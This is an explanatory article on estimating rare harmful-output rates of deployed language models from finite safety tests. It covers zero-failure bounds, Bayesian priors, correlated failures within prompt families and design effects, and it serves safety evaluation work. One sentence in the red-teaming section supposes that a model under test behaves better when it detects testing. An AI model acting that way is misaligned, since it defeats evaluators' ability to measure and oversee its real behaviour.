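# Estimating Rare Catastrophic Failure Rates of Deployed AI Models When Errors Are Correlated

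## What is being estimated, and why failures cluster

Before releasing a model, AI developers test it on a set of prompts and count the harmful outputs. For the gravest harms the count may well be zero, and the developer then has to estimate from a finite test how often the model will fail in public use. Statisticians and reliability engineers call this rare-event estimation and have many methods for it. The simplest methods assume that test results are independent. That assumption is often wrong for AI models, because a model that fails on one prompt tends to fail on similar prompts, and because everyone using a given version is using the same trained weights.

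Tests also contain far fewer queries than deployed models receive. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries. By mid-2025, people were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day, or roughly 29,000 a second, according to the United Nations University article *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. A test of 10,000 prompts therefore matches about a third of a second of use. Weekly users have since grown from about 700 million to 1.2 billion, so the daily volume is probably higher now. An OpenAI product head gave the 1.2 billion figure in November 2026, according to *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

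### Failure, failure rate and per-query risk

A *failure* is an output or action that meets a stated definition of severe harm, as judged by a stated grader. Changing the definition or the grader changes the estimated failure rate, even if the model stays the same. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used an automated judge that scores each output from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and counted scores of 0.75 and above as harmful. A cut-off of 0.5 would have given the same or higher figures. Jones and colleagues studied requests for dangerous chemical and biological instructions, using several proxies for failure. Two of these were the model producing one specific harmful sentence and a telltale keyword appearing anywhere in the answer, which are different events with different probabilities.

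The *failure rate* is the probability that one query drawn from deployment traffic produces a failure, so a rate measured on other queries may differ. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu et al., 2026) cites a 0.0559% violation rate for GPT-5.2 Thinking, an earlier OpenAI model, on the company's internal safety benchmarks, and converts it to more than 500 failures per million queries. That conversion is correct for queries like those in the benchmarks. If developers fill such benchmarks with requests chosen to provoke violations, the rate in ordinary traffic could be far lower, and the difference can't be calculated from the benchmark score alone.

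The *per-query risk* is the probability that one fixed query produces a failure when the model's output is sampled. Language models usually pick each word, or piece of a word, at random from a set of weighted options, so the same prompt can bring a refusal ten times and a harmful answer on the eleventh. Jones and colleagues call this quantity the elicitation probability; Angell and colleagues call it query-risk. Write r(x) for the per-query risk of query x and μ for the failure rate. Then μ is the average of r over the traffic:

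μ = E[r(X)], where X is a query drawn at random from deployment.

Chance therefore enters twice, once in which query arrives and once in which output the model samples. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two with the law of total variance, calling the part due to the choice of question "data noise" and the part due to the sampled answer "prediction noise". For a result that is either a failure (1) or not (0), the split is

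μ(1 − μ) = Var[r(X)] + E[r(X)(1 − r(X))].

The left side is the total variance of one result. On the right, the first term measures how much the risk differs from query to query, and the second measures the randomness that remains once the query is fixed. A tester can shrink the second term by sampling many outputs per prompt and averaging. This leaves the first term unchanged, and the tester can reduce its effect on the estimate only by using more prompts.

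Repeated sampling reveals a lot about how a model handles the prompts an evaluator already has. Angell and colleagues gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak (wording meant to trick a model past its refusals). When each model produced one answer per request by always picking the most likely next token, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 random samples per request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them and Qwen to 63.9%. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Some of the increase may be grader error, since a grader that wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless outputs would flag about 63% of requests at least once after 10,000 samples, even if every output were harmless. Still, the results suggest that one harmless answer is weak evidence that a prompt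 is safe.

### Where failures cluster

At the lowest level, failures cluster among *repeated outputs to one prompt*. If r(x) is 0.3 for some prompt, about thirty of a hundred samples will be failures, and a tester who treats each as a separate discovery will count the same weakness thirty times.

The next level up from single prompts is the *prompt family*, a group of prompts that share a topic, template or trick, so that the model tends to fail on many of them or on none. For example, a model that answers a request it would normally refuse because the request is framed as fiction may well do the same for a hundred different stories. Risk can still vary within a family. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewordings of a query can change its risk by several orders of magnitude, so the model may respond quite differently to two prompts that look similar to a human reader. The useful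 way to group prompts is by what triggers the failure, which the tester often doesn't know in advance.

Then there is the *model version*. A fault that training put into the weights is present in every copy of that version at once.

The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, measures this likeness. It ranges from 0, where results within a family are independent, to 1, where they are all the same.

### Scattered and bunched failures

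Correlation changes how failures cluster but not how many to expect. The expected total over n queries is the sum of the n individual failure probabilities, nμ, because expectations add whether or not the events are related.

A small slip in Angell and colleagues' paper shows the difference between the average number of failures and the probability of at least one. They note that a risk of one in a million per query, at a million queries a day, produces on average at least one harmful output daily. They support this with the probability of at least one failure, 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, which they round to 1. The formula actually gives 63%. It assumes that failures are independent, in which case more than a third of days pass without one and about a quarter have two or more. The average remains one a day even if failures are correlated.

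Two systems can both average one failure per million queries but fail in different patterns. In the first, each query fails independently with probability one in a million. The second has a 1% chance of carrying a fault that causes 100 failures per million queries. Without the fault, it never fails, so its average is 0.01 × 100 = 1 per million.

| Over one million queries | Scattered | Bunched |
|---|---|---|
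| Expected failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of no failures | 37% | 99% |
| Chance of ten or more | about 1 in 9 million | 1% |
| Standard deviation of the count | 1 | 10 |

The standard deviation of 10 also follows from the law of total variance. Ordinary random variation contributes a variance of 1, as in the scattered system, and uncertainty about whether the fault is present adds 0.01 × 0.99 × 100² = 99. The total variance is 100, and its square root is 10.

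More traffic reduces the relative variation in the number of failures for the scattered system, but not for the bunched one. Over a year at a million queries a day, the scattered system will produce about 365 failures, give or take 19, while the bunched system will produce either none or about 36,500. Any system deployed under the bunched description has a failure rate of either zero or 100 per million. The rate of one per million is an average over the systems that might have been deployed.

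Whether bunching is worse depends on the harm. If each failure does a fixed amount of damage and the damage adds up, the two systems are equally bad on average. If a hundred failures in a day would overwhelm whoever has to respond, the bunched system is much worse. But its fault is easier to notice and remove, whereas the scattered system has no single cause to fix. When the fault is present, the first failure comes after about 10,000 queries on average, and an operator who spots it and withdraws the model prevents nearly all the rest.

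### The example population

An invented population with a known failure rate makes it possible to check what each method of estimation would have concluded. In this *example population*, one hazardous prompt family makes up 1 in 10,000 queries, and the model fails on 20% of them. To keep things simple, every query in the family has the same per-query risk of 0.2. All other traffic, whatever family it belongs to, has a per-query risk of one in 100 million. The failure rate is then

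μ = 0.0001 × 0.2 + 0.9999 × 0.00000001 ≈ 0.00002,

or about 2 in 100,000. At a million queries a day, about 100 queries come from the hazardous family and 20 of them end in failure. The whole of the remaining traffic adds one failure every hundred days or so. At ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume the same rate would mean some 50,000 failures a day.

The correlation also follows from Wang's split. The variance due to which query arrives is about 0.0001 × 0.2² = 0.000004, and the total variance of one result is about 0.00002. Their ratio, 0.2, is the intra-cluster correlation, which means that one fifth of the variance comes from which family a query belongs to and the rest from sampling the output. Even this smaller share greatly weakens a test built from families.

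The *standard test* has 10,000 prompts. The tester draws 200 families at random, in proportion to their share of traffic, takes 50 prompts from each, and samples one output per prompt. Each draw misses the hazardous family with probability 0.9999, so all 200 miss it with probability

0.9999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.980,

which leaves a chance of about 2% that the hazardous family is in the test at all. If it is, its 50 prompts will almost certainly expose it, since the chance that all 50 pass is 0.8⁵⁰, or about 1 in 70,000. The harmless-looking families contribute almost nothing: 10,000 prompts at one in 100 million each add a chance of 1 in 10,000. Overall, the standard test turns up at least one failure about 2% of the time.

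Now let the tester draw 10,000 prompts independently from the traffic. Each fails with probability 0.00002, and the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − 0.00002)^10,000 ≈ 0.18.

So the standard test detects the problem 2% of the time and the independent test 18%, even though they are equal in size and cost and have the same expected number of failures, 0.2. When the independent test finds any failures, it usually finds only one. The standard test finds none in 98 runs out of 100 and around ten in each of the other two, so it almost never produces an estimate near the true rate. Ten failures in 10,000 prompts would suggest a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, which is fifty times the true rate.

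Most of the loss comes from drawing too many prompts from each family. Ten prompts from the hazardous family would expose it 89% of the time, so the other forty add little. Spreading the same 10,000 prompts over 1,000 families, ten to each, would raise the chance of detection to about 8.5%.

### Evidence that failures are systematic

This matters in practice because real models do not fail at random. Kim and colleagues examined this using arithmetic word problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics exercises on which good models now score close to 100%. They turned nine problems into templates with slots for names, objects and numbers, generated about 100,000 versions of each, and ran three fairly small models on them: Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b at its low reasoning setting, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They counted a model as failing on a version if the majority vote over several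 sampled answers was wrong.

Failures were concentrated on a few input values. In one template, 86% of Qwen's failures occurred when the sugar-to-water ratio specified 1 cup of water, which led the model to convert cups into teaspoons unnecessarily. In another, 82% of gpt-oss's failures involved the fraction 2/7. For example, it gave two sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24. In a template where 81% of Gemini's failures involved an area of 35, the model got the multiplication 35 × 43 wrong. These values would have been hard to identify as hazards beforehand. Kim and colleagues use this concentration to estimate failure rates from far fewer samples.

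Those three cases are among the most striking. To measure concentration more generally, the researchers scored how unevenly failures were spread over a slot's possible values, where 0 means an even spread and values near 1 mean that almost all failures fall on a few values. The most uneven slot often scored around 0.9, but Gemini reached only 0.21 on a template where it failed 2.59% of the time, against 0.98 on the template with the troublesome 35. Failures looked more concentrated where they were rarer, which is worrying for anyone studying rare failures. Some of that pattern may be an artefact, because a few dozen failures scattered over many values will look uneven by chance.

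The design also favours finding concentrated failures, because majority voting removes a model's occasional errors and keeps its consistent ones. The measured unevenness grew with the number of votes. Users normally get one output, so real traffic contains more occasional errors. Kim and colleagues also excluded pairs of model and template with too few failures to analyse, and the failures they studied were wrong sums, which are very different from severe harms. Jones and colleagues study behaviour closer to the harms at issue, including requests for dangerous substances and tests of power-seeking, and they too report that much of the deployment risk frequently comes from the queries with the highest per-query risk. However, their observation concerns single queries and does not show how similar the riskiest ones are to each other.

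## What a test with no failures proves if the tests are independent

A tester who draws 10,000 prompts independently from the example population's traffic has an 82% chance of finding no failures. A test with no failures is evidence against a high failure rate, because a model with a high rate would probably have failed at least once, but it doesn't show that the rate is zero.

### The zero-failure bound

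Suppose that each of n prompts fails independently with the same probability p. Random draws from traffic meet this condition even if some queries are far riskier than others, because before the draw every prompt has the same chance, μ, of producing a failure. All n prompts pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The tester picks a small error probability α, usually 5%, and finds the rate at which a clean test would be exactly that unlikely:

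(1 − p)^n = α, so 1 − p = α^(1/n), and p = 1 − α^(1/n).

This is the zero-failure bound at confidence 1 − α. At any higher rate, a clean test would have a probability below α.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is roughly −ln(α)/n. At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is 2.996, which gives the *rule of three*: after n clean trials, the rate is at most about 3/n. Its usual source is a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?", in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons reporting no deaths in a series of keyhole operations, provided the series had more than 30 patients. For 30 patients, the rule gives an upper bound of 10%, and the exact formula gives 9.5%.

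Ten thousand prompts without a failure therefore put an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on the failure rate, which allows up to 300 failures a day at a million queries a day. The example population produces 20 a day, so the bound is correct but fifteen times the true rate.

Solving for n gives n = ln(α)/ln(1 − p), the test size needed for a target bound. *CORE-RL* (2026), on the certification of AI control policies, gives 45 clean episodes for a bound of 5% at 90% confidence. A bound of one in a million at 95% confidence requires about 3 million clean prompts.

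The 95% describes how often the method gives a correct bound over repeated tests. About 150,000 prompts with no failures would lower the bound to 2 in 100,000, the example population's true rate. But at that rate, a test of that size would produce three failures on average, and would produce none only 5% of the time.

The guarantee also requires the tester to fix the system before seeing the results. In *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers*, Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024) applied zero-failure testing to software that estimates shoppers' ages. They set the cut-off age after the test, just high enough for the software to catch every minor in the sample, and they acknowledge that this could make the reliability estimate optimistic. A developer who patches a model until it produces no failures on a fixed set of prompts has the same problem, and needs new prompts to claim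 the bound.

### When the test finds failures

The Clopper-Pearson interval extends the calculation to any number of failures. After k failures, its upper limit is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would have probability α/2, and its lower limit is the rate at which k or more would. Using α/2 instead of α raises the 95% upper limit after a test with no failures from 3/n to about 3.7/n. A tester who needs only the upper limit can use α. For 10,000 prompts, the one-sided 95% upper limits are 3.0 in 10,000 after no failures, 4.7 after one, 6.3 after two and 17 after ten.

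The interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, and often more, so it tends to be wider than necessary, as *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) notes. In the example population, the two-sided interval from 10,000 independent prompts misses the true rate only when the test finds two or more failures, which happens in 1.8% of tests.

Independence is easiest to defend when every sample comes from the same prompt. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, applied the interval to repeated samples from one prompt to bound per-query risk. At a temperature of 0.7 (a setting that controls how random the output is), they saw no harmful answers to their example prompt, so the lower limit stayed at zero. At 1.0 they saw four, and the limits jumped with each one. They then developed a way to search for likely harmful continuations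 and add up the model's probabilities for them. The total is a lower limit that holds with certainty if the grader is right. These results apply only to the prompt tested.

Extending a test after a failure weakens the guarantee. *CORE-RL* suggests sampling more only while certification still looks feasible. Suppose a tester wants to show with 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. The tester passes a system that completes 45 episodes without a failure, but after one failure extends the test to 77 episodes, the number that would suffice with one failure. A system that fails exactly 5% of the time then has two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 10% to about 14.5%. The tester can avoid this by fixing the sample size in advance or using a method that accounts for checking the results repeatedly.

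### How much a clean benchmark should change an assessor's mind

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates the probability that a benchmark of n independent tests would show no failures when the harm rate is p as (1 − p)^n. The table shows Kaur's figures and a row for the example population, calculated with the same formula.

| True failure rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
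|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 2 in 100,000 (example population) | 99.0% | 95.9% | 81.9% | 13.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Kaur then compared eight evaluation suites with the sizes needed to keep the chance of seeing no failures below 5%. At a harm rate of 1%, a suite needs 299 prompts, and seven of the eight are that large. At 0.1% it needs about 3,000, but the largest suite has 2,100. At 1 in 100,000 it needs about 300,000. If a model responds harmlessly to all 520 requests in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, the result bounds its harm rate at 0.57%. Comparing two models takes more data than bounding the rate of one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%, a tester needs about 3,700 prompts per model. With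 the eight suites, that chance ranges from 15% to 59%.

The audit takes only the size of each suite as input and assumes the harm rates. It also makes the field's testing look slightly better than it is, because the largest and smallest suites don't count harmful outputs. The largest is a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, and the smallest, XSTest, contributes 250 harmless prompts that measure needless refusals.

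A clean result can also be weighed as evidence between two hypotheses. Say the model fails either at rate p or at half that rate. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a clean test under the worse hypothesis divided by its probability under the better one:

Λ = [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]^n ≈ e^(−np/2).

The new odds of the worse hypothesis are its prior odds multiplied by Λ. For 520 prompts and p = 0.1%, Λ is 0.77, so an assessor who gave the worse hypothesis a 50% probability before the test should give it 44% afterward. In the example population, an assessor who thinks failure rates of 1 and 2 in 100,000 are equally likely should lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 47.5% after 10,000 prompts without a failure.

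Kaur also finds that above a harm rate of about 0.13%, a clean result on 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a single failure. At a rate of 1% it is 1.4 times as strong, but both results then favour the safer hypothesis. As Kaur notes, one failure in 520 favours that hypothesis at any rate above about 0.27%, because more failures would be expected under the worse one. A clean test therefore outweighs a failure that favours the worse hypothesis only between 0.13% and 0.27%. Below 0.13%, the failure is stronger evidence. As the rate p falls, the failure's likelihood ratio approaches 2, while the clean test's approaches 1, which is no evidence.

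If releasing an unsafe model would be a hundred times as bad as a needless delay, the assessor should release only when the odds of the worse hypothesis are below 1 to 100. Starting from even odds, that takes 9,204 clean prompts at p = 0.1%, 92,097 at 0.01%, and about 460,000 at the example population's rate.

Kaur puts the feasible maximum for a benchmark at 100,000 independent trials, and concludes that for failure rates below about 1.4 in 100,000, a benchmark with no failures cannot even halve the odds. That maximum is an assumption about budgets. Angell and colleagues sampled over 3 million outputs from each of their models, but from only 313 requests, so independent prompts seem scarcer than computing power.

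### What counts as one trial

All these formulas depend on n, which is easy to miscount. Red-teamers, who try to provoke failures, usually choose each message in light of the last reply. An expert may send a hundred messages this way, and Kaur counts them as one trial. The messages aren't independent, and they don't all have the same probability of provoking a failure, because an early reply can steer the whole campaign towards a weakness or away from it. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed and carrying nothing over.

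A single clean campaign of a hundred messages gives an upper bound of 95% on the probability that such a campaign succeeds, and five clean campaigns lower the bound to 45%. Both bounds apply to campaigns, not to queries from ordinary traffic. Treating the hundred messages as separate trials would wrongly give a bound of about 3%.

A single failed campaign can still be strong evidence of safety if the campaign would succeed against most unsafe models and few safe ones. In Kaur's illustration, a procedure succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, and one failed attempt gives as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. If the procedure also succeeds against 85% of safe models, even five failed attempts give slightly less evidence than that. These success rates are hypothetical. To measure the rate against unsafe models, a tester needs a model known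 to have the dangerous capability, and the estimate will be too high if the model under test behaves better when it detects testing.

Developers publish results in different units. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined selected reports of zero or near-zero results. OpenAI's covered repeated runs of one task, Anthropic's counted tasks with 30 attempts each, and Google's counted a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. None of these counts can be used directly as n. A reported "0%" with no count is also ambiguous, because if the developer rounded to the nearest whole per cent, there could have been as many as 49 failures in 10,000.

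### Adding prior knowledge

A Bayesian assessor starts with a probability distribution over possible failure rates and updates it with the test results. The usual choice is a Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution, which is roughly equivalent to having already seen *a* + *b* trials, of which *a* failed. After *r* failures in *n* trials, it becomes Beta(*a* + *r*, *b* + *n* − *r*).

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show how strongly the choice of prior affects the bound when r is zero. Their example, from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, is a new X-ray contrast agent that caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three bounds the risk at 1.8%, and a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), gives almost the same figure. But statisticians have several priors that supposedly express ignorance, and a symmetric prior, Beta(a, a), can bring the bound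 as close to zero as one likes if a is small enough. After ten clean trials, the possible bounds run from almost zero to 23.8%. More data reduces the difference between the bounds but not their ratio. After 10,000 clean prompts, the uniform prior gives 3.0 in 10,000 and another standard choice, Beta(0.5, 0.5), gives 1.9 in 10,000.

Winkler and colleagues prefer to include existing evidence. The old agent caused reactions in 0.15% of patients, so they took that as the prior mean and assumed a 95% chance that the new agent's risk was below 0.75%. After the 167 cases without a reaction, the 95% upper limit was 0.11%, a sixteenth of the rule-of-three limit. The data lowered the limit sevenfold from 0.75%, and the prior accounts for the rest of the difference from the rule of three.

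They also warn against using an upper bound as a forecast. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme after about 13,000 negatives. Using the rule of three for the false-positive rate gave a 1.8% probability that she had the disorder, while their own estimate of the average rate gave 5.3%, so the supposedly cautious input made the danger look smaller. Expected harm should also be calculated from the average. With a uniform prior, 10,000 clean prompts imply an average of about 100 failures a day at a million queries a day, not the upper bound of 300.

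A strong prior can replace a great deal of testing. A Beta(1, b) prior has exactly the same effect as b extra clean prompts. For 10,000 clean prompts to give a bound of one in a million, b must be nearly 2,990,000. An assessor with that prior was already 95% sure before the test that the rate was below 1.003 in a million.

### The limits of testing ultra-reliable software

Software engineers met this problem in aviation, where some equipment had to have a failure probability of around one in a billion per hour. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long software would have to run to check such figures. A failure probability of one in a billion per ten-hour flight means an average of one failure every 10 billion hours. A single copy would take an average of 1.14 million years to fail, and 10,000 copies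 running at the same time would take 114 years to produce one failure among them.

Fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement doesn't make the method practical. In one program, successive fixes cut the failure probability per input from 98% to 0.08%. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

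Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. With one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, the expected testing time falls to 1.3 years. Language models partly fit this exception because a developer can run many queries at once. But bounding the failure rate at one in a billion would take 3 billion prompts without a failure, which is more than a day of ChatGPT's mid-2025 traffic.

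Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning. With a prior meant to express ignorance, a system that has run for t hours without failing has a 50% chance of running for another t hours without failing. By the same rule, a model that has answered 10,000 queries without failing has a 50% chance of getting through the next 10,000, which at a million queries a day arrive in under fifteen minutes. They also calculate what an assessor must believe before a 1,000-hour test to conclude, if the system doesn't fail, that it has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. In one of their examples, the prior probability is already 45.8%, and the test raises it to 50%.

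Littlewood and Strigini accept in principle that developers know far more about a system than its test results, but doubt that this other evidence is strong enough to establish ultra-high reliability. If a development method has produced n successes in n attempts, an assessor who began in ignorance should expect the next to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 90% after eight. Assessors also seldom know whether a past product was a success, which here means that it really was ultra-reliable. A mathematical proof covers a formal description of the software, and that description may not match the product or its surroundings. Bridge builders can add a safety margin because a structure that survives a heavy load should survive a lighter one, but software that handles one input correctly may fail on a similar one. Language models seem to have the same problem, since innocent rewordings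 can change a query's risk by orders of magnitude.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), the same two researchers stood by the argument but denied that they had set a fixed numerical limit. They wrote that cheaper computing had made much longer tests possible, so doubts about the test equipment and about whatever judges the answers now mattered more. They also argued that good engineering practice is better evidence that a system has no faults than that its failure rate is below some figure. Strong evidence of this kind could help a great deal, but a short test adds little to it. An assessor who initially considers a perfect model and one that fails at the example population's rate equally likely would be only 55% sure of perfection after 10,000 prompts without a failure, and would need about 147,000 to reach 95%.

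The alternative is to require less reliability from the software. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) cite British nuclear guidance that barred safety analysts from assuming that critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Plants that needed a lower overall risk had to achieve it with separate safety mechanisms.

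## Correcting the bound when test prompts come in families

The standard test has 10,000 prompts but samples the traffic only 200 times, once per family. The zero-failure bound treats every prompt as a separate trial, so a run without failures appears to cap the failure rate at 0.03%. Suppose hazardous families were fifteen times as common as in the example population, which would make the failure rate 0.03%. If the 95% bound were valid, such a system would pass without a failure only 5% of the time. But the standard test would miss every hazardous family, and so find no failures, 74% of the time.

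### Design effect and effective sample size

Take one family of m prompts. Each result has variance σ² = μ(1 − μ), and any two results from the same family have covariance ρσ². The variance of the family's failure count adds up m variances and m(m − 1) covariances:

mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ].

If the prompts were independent, the variance would be mσ². Clustering therefore multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, a factor called the *design effect*. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent prompts that would estimate the rate equally precisely. With ρ = 0.1, families of 50 prompts have a design effect of 5.9, so the standard test's 10,000 prompts give the same precision as about 1,695 independent ones.

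The loss can be severe in tests of language models. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which individuals models name, ρ within a prompt was 0.258, so 2,400 answers carried as much information as 407 independent ones. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) generated 6,690 multiple-choice questions from 118 rules for maintaining industrial equipment, and estimates that these carry the information of about 130 independent ones, which implies a ρ of about 0.9. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, ran each of 225 short scenarios 30 times at a temperature of 0, where answers hardly vary between runs. Counting all 6,750 runs as independent would have made the standard errors too small by a factor of about 5.5, the square root of 30.

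Adding prompts from the same family can't fully offset the correlation between them, because the family's effective sample size only approaches 1/ρ as m grows. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports correlations of 0.50 to 0.93 between a model's repeated ratings of the same item on one benchmark, which made ten ratings equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

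Developers seldom publish enough data to make the correction. Kaur cites the Claude 2 model card, in which Anthropic reported harmful answers on four of 328 held-out prompts. Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt, and about half the answers to one of those four prompts were harmful. It did not report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful, so outsiders cannot calculate the rate per answer or the correlation. In nine such documents from leading developers, Kaur found one harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator, and no measure of dependence.

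### Why clustered standard errors return zero

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which need no separate estimate of ρ. The analyst subtracts the overall mean s̄ from each result s, adds up these differences within each family, squares the totals and adds them:

SE² = (1/n²) × Σ over families [Σ over prompts (s − s̄)]².

If results in a family tend to deviate from the mean in the same direction, their deviations add up and the standard error grows. On evaluations of Anthropic models, Miller found that clustered standard errors were 3.05 times the ordinary ones for DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, and 1.88 times for MGSM, which poses the same math problems in several languages. For RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was only 1.10.

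When a test finds no failures, every result equals the mean, so the standard error is zero and the 95% interval for the failure rate runs from zero to zero. Coding a pass as 1 instead of 0 doesn't change the standard error. A cluster bootstrap gives the same interval, because resampling whole families from a test with no failures only produces more tests with no failures.

In the example population, the standard test finds no failures 98% of the time, and each time the interval excludes the true rate. When the test includes the hazardous family, ten failures among that family's fifty prompts give an estimate of 0.1% plus or minus 0.2%, which includes the true rate only because the interval is so wide. The nominal 95% interval therefore contains the true rate about 2% of the time.

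When a survey records no events, its estimated variance is zero and its effective sample size is undefined (Parker, Talih and Malec, 2017, *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions*). Under these standards, US health statisticians use the full sample size instead and send the estimate to an official for review. For the standard test, that would mean reporting the bound for independent prompts and relying on the reviewer to notice the problem.

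### The probability of a clean family

A bound requires the probability that an entire family passes. Let each family have its own failure probability, drawn from a Beta(a, b) distribution. Chatfield and Farewell (2021), in *Understanding between-cluster variation in prevalence*, give the values that produce a chosen mean μ and correlation ρ:

a = μ(1 − ρ)/ρ and b = (1 − μ)(1 − ρ)/ρ.

The number of failures in a family then has a *beta-binomial* distribution. The first prompt passes with probability b/(a + b). Every pass is evidence that the family is harmless and adds 1 to b, just as clean trials update a Bayesian assessor's prior. Multiplying the successive probabilities gives

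P(clean family) = b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + m − 1)/(a + b + m − 1),

the same product that *A Bayesian Hierarchical Hurdle Beta-Binomial Model for Survey-Weighted Bounded Counts* (2026) uses for the chance of a zero count. All 200 families pass with this probability raised to the power 200. Setting the result to 0.05 with ρ = 0.1 and solving for μ gives a bound of 0.086%.

The product implies that when failures are rare, the next prompt after j clean ones from the same family counts as k/(k + j) of an independent prompt, where k = (1 − ρ)/ρ, which is 9 here. The first prompt counts in full, the second as 0.9, the tenth as 0.5 and the fiftieth as 0.16. Together the fifty count as 17.4 independent prompts, and the whole test counts as about 3,470.

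### Four bounds from one clean test

The same 200 clean families of fifty support very different bounds, depending on what the tester assumes about clustering.

| Assumption | Average failures in a failing family | 95% bound | Failures a day at the bound, per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts are independent | 1 | 0.03% | 300 |
| Beta-binomial, ρ = 0.1 | 2.9 | 0.09% | 860 |
| Effective sample size, ρ = 0.1 | 5.9 | 0.18% | 1,770 |
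| Each family fails entirely or not at all | 50 | 1.5% | 14,900 |

Each bound is the failure rate at which the tester should expect about three failing families, because the probability of seeing no failures is then about 5% (the rule of three). When each failing family contains more failures, three failing families correspond to a higher overall failure rate, so the bound is higher.

The beta-binomial and effective-size bounds use the same ρ but average over failing families differently. When failures are rare and one prompt fails, each of the other 49 in its family fails with probability close to ρ. A randomly chosen failure therefore belongs to a family with 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9 failures on average, which is the design effect. This average gives more weight to families with more failures. Counting each failing family once gives a lower average, 2.9 in the beta-binomial model, because many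 failing families have only one or two failures. The chance of a clean test depends on the number of failing families, so 2.9 is the relevant figure if the model is right.

Inserting an effective sample size into the binomial formula is only a heuristic, because the design effect corrects the variance, and distributions with the same mean and variance can have different probabilities of zero failures. Kaur also objects that the exact binomial interval requires a whole number of independent trials, while effective sample sizes are usually fractional. In medical statistics, *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* advises care with design effects when outcomes are rare and suggests simulation instead. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* recommends using ρ for yes-or-no outcomes unless the proportion is very small.

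The effective-size bound is a heuristic, but for rare failures and a correct ρ it is conservative whatever the distribution of risk, because an average weighted towards the worst families is never lower than the plain average. This agrees with experience in official statistics, where substituting the effective sample size is routine. CDC's *Health, United States* describes the method as performing well for proportions near zero and as generally conservative.

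The beta-binomial, which Kaur recommends as the principled route, has no such protection. In the example population, ρ is 0.2 and a failing family has about ten failures every time. A tester who knew ρ but assumed a beta distribution would expect only 4.6 failures per failing family and report a bound of 0.14%. A system with that failure rate, all of it in families that fail 20% of the time, would pass the standard test 25% of the time. The correct bound for this structure is 0.30%, and the effective sample size gives 0.32%. The beta-binomial gives the right answer for populations with a smooth range of family risks, but the case that matters here is a few very bad families among thousands of harmless ones.

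### A clean test contains no information about ρ

Statisticians estimate ρ by comparing how much results vary between families with how much they vary within them. In a clean test, there is no variation of either kind. The best-fitting failure rate is zero, and at that rate every value of ρ predicts the same results. In the example population, the 2% of standard tests that hit the hazardous family would give quite a good estimate of ρ, with ten failures in fifty giving 0.18. The other 98% need a correction, but ρ can't be estimated from their results. Kaur's reporting template asks for a ρ "estimated from the run, or an upper bound", and after a clean run only an upper bound is possible.

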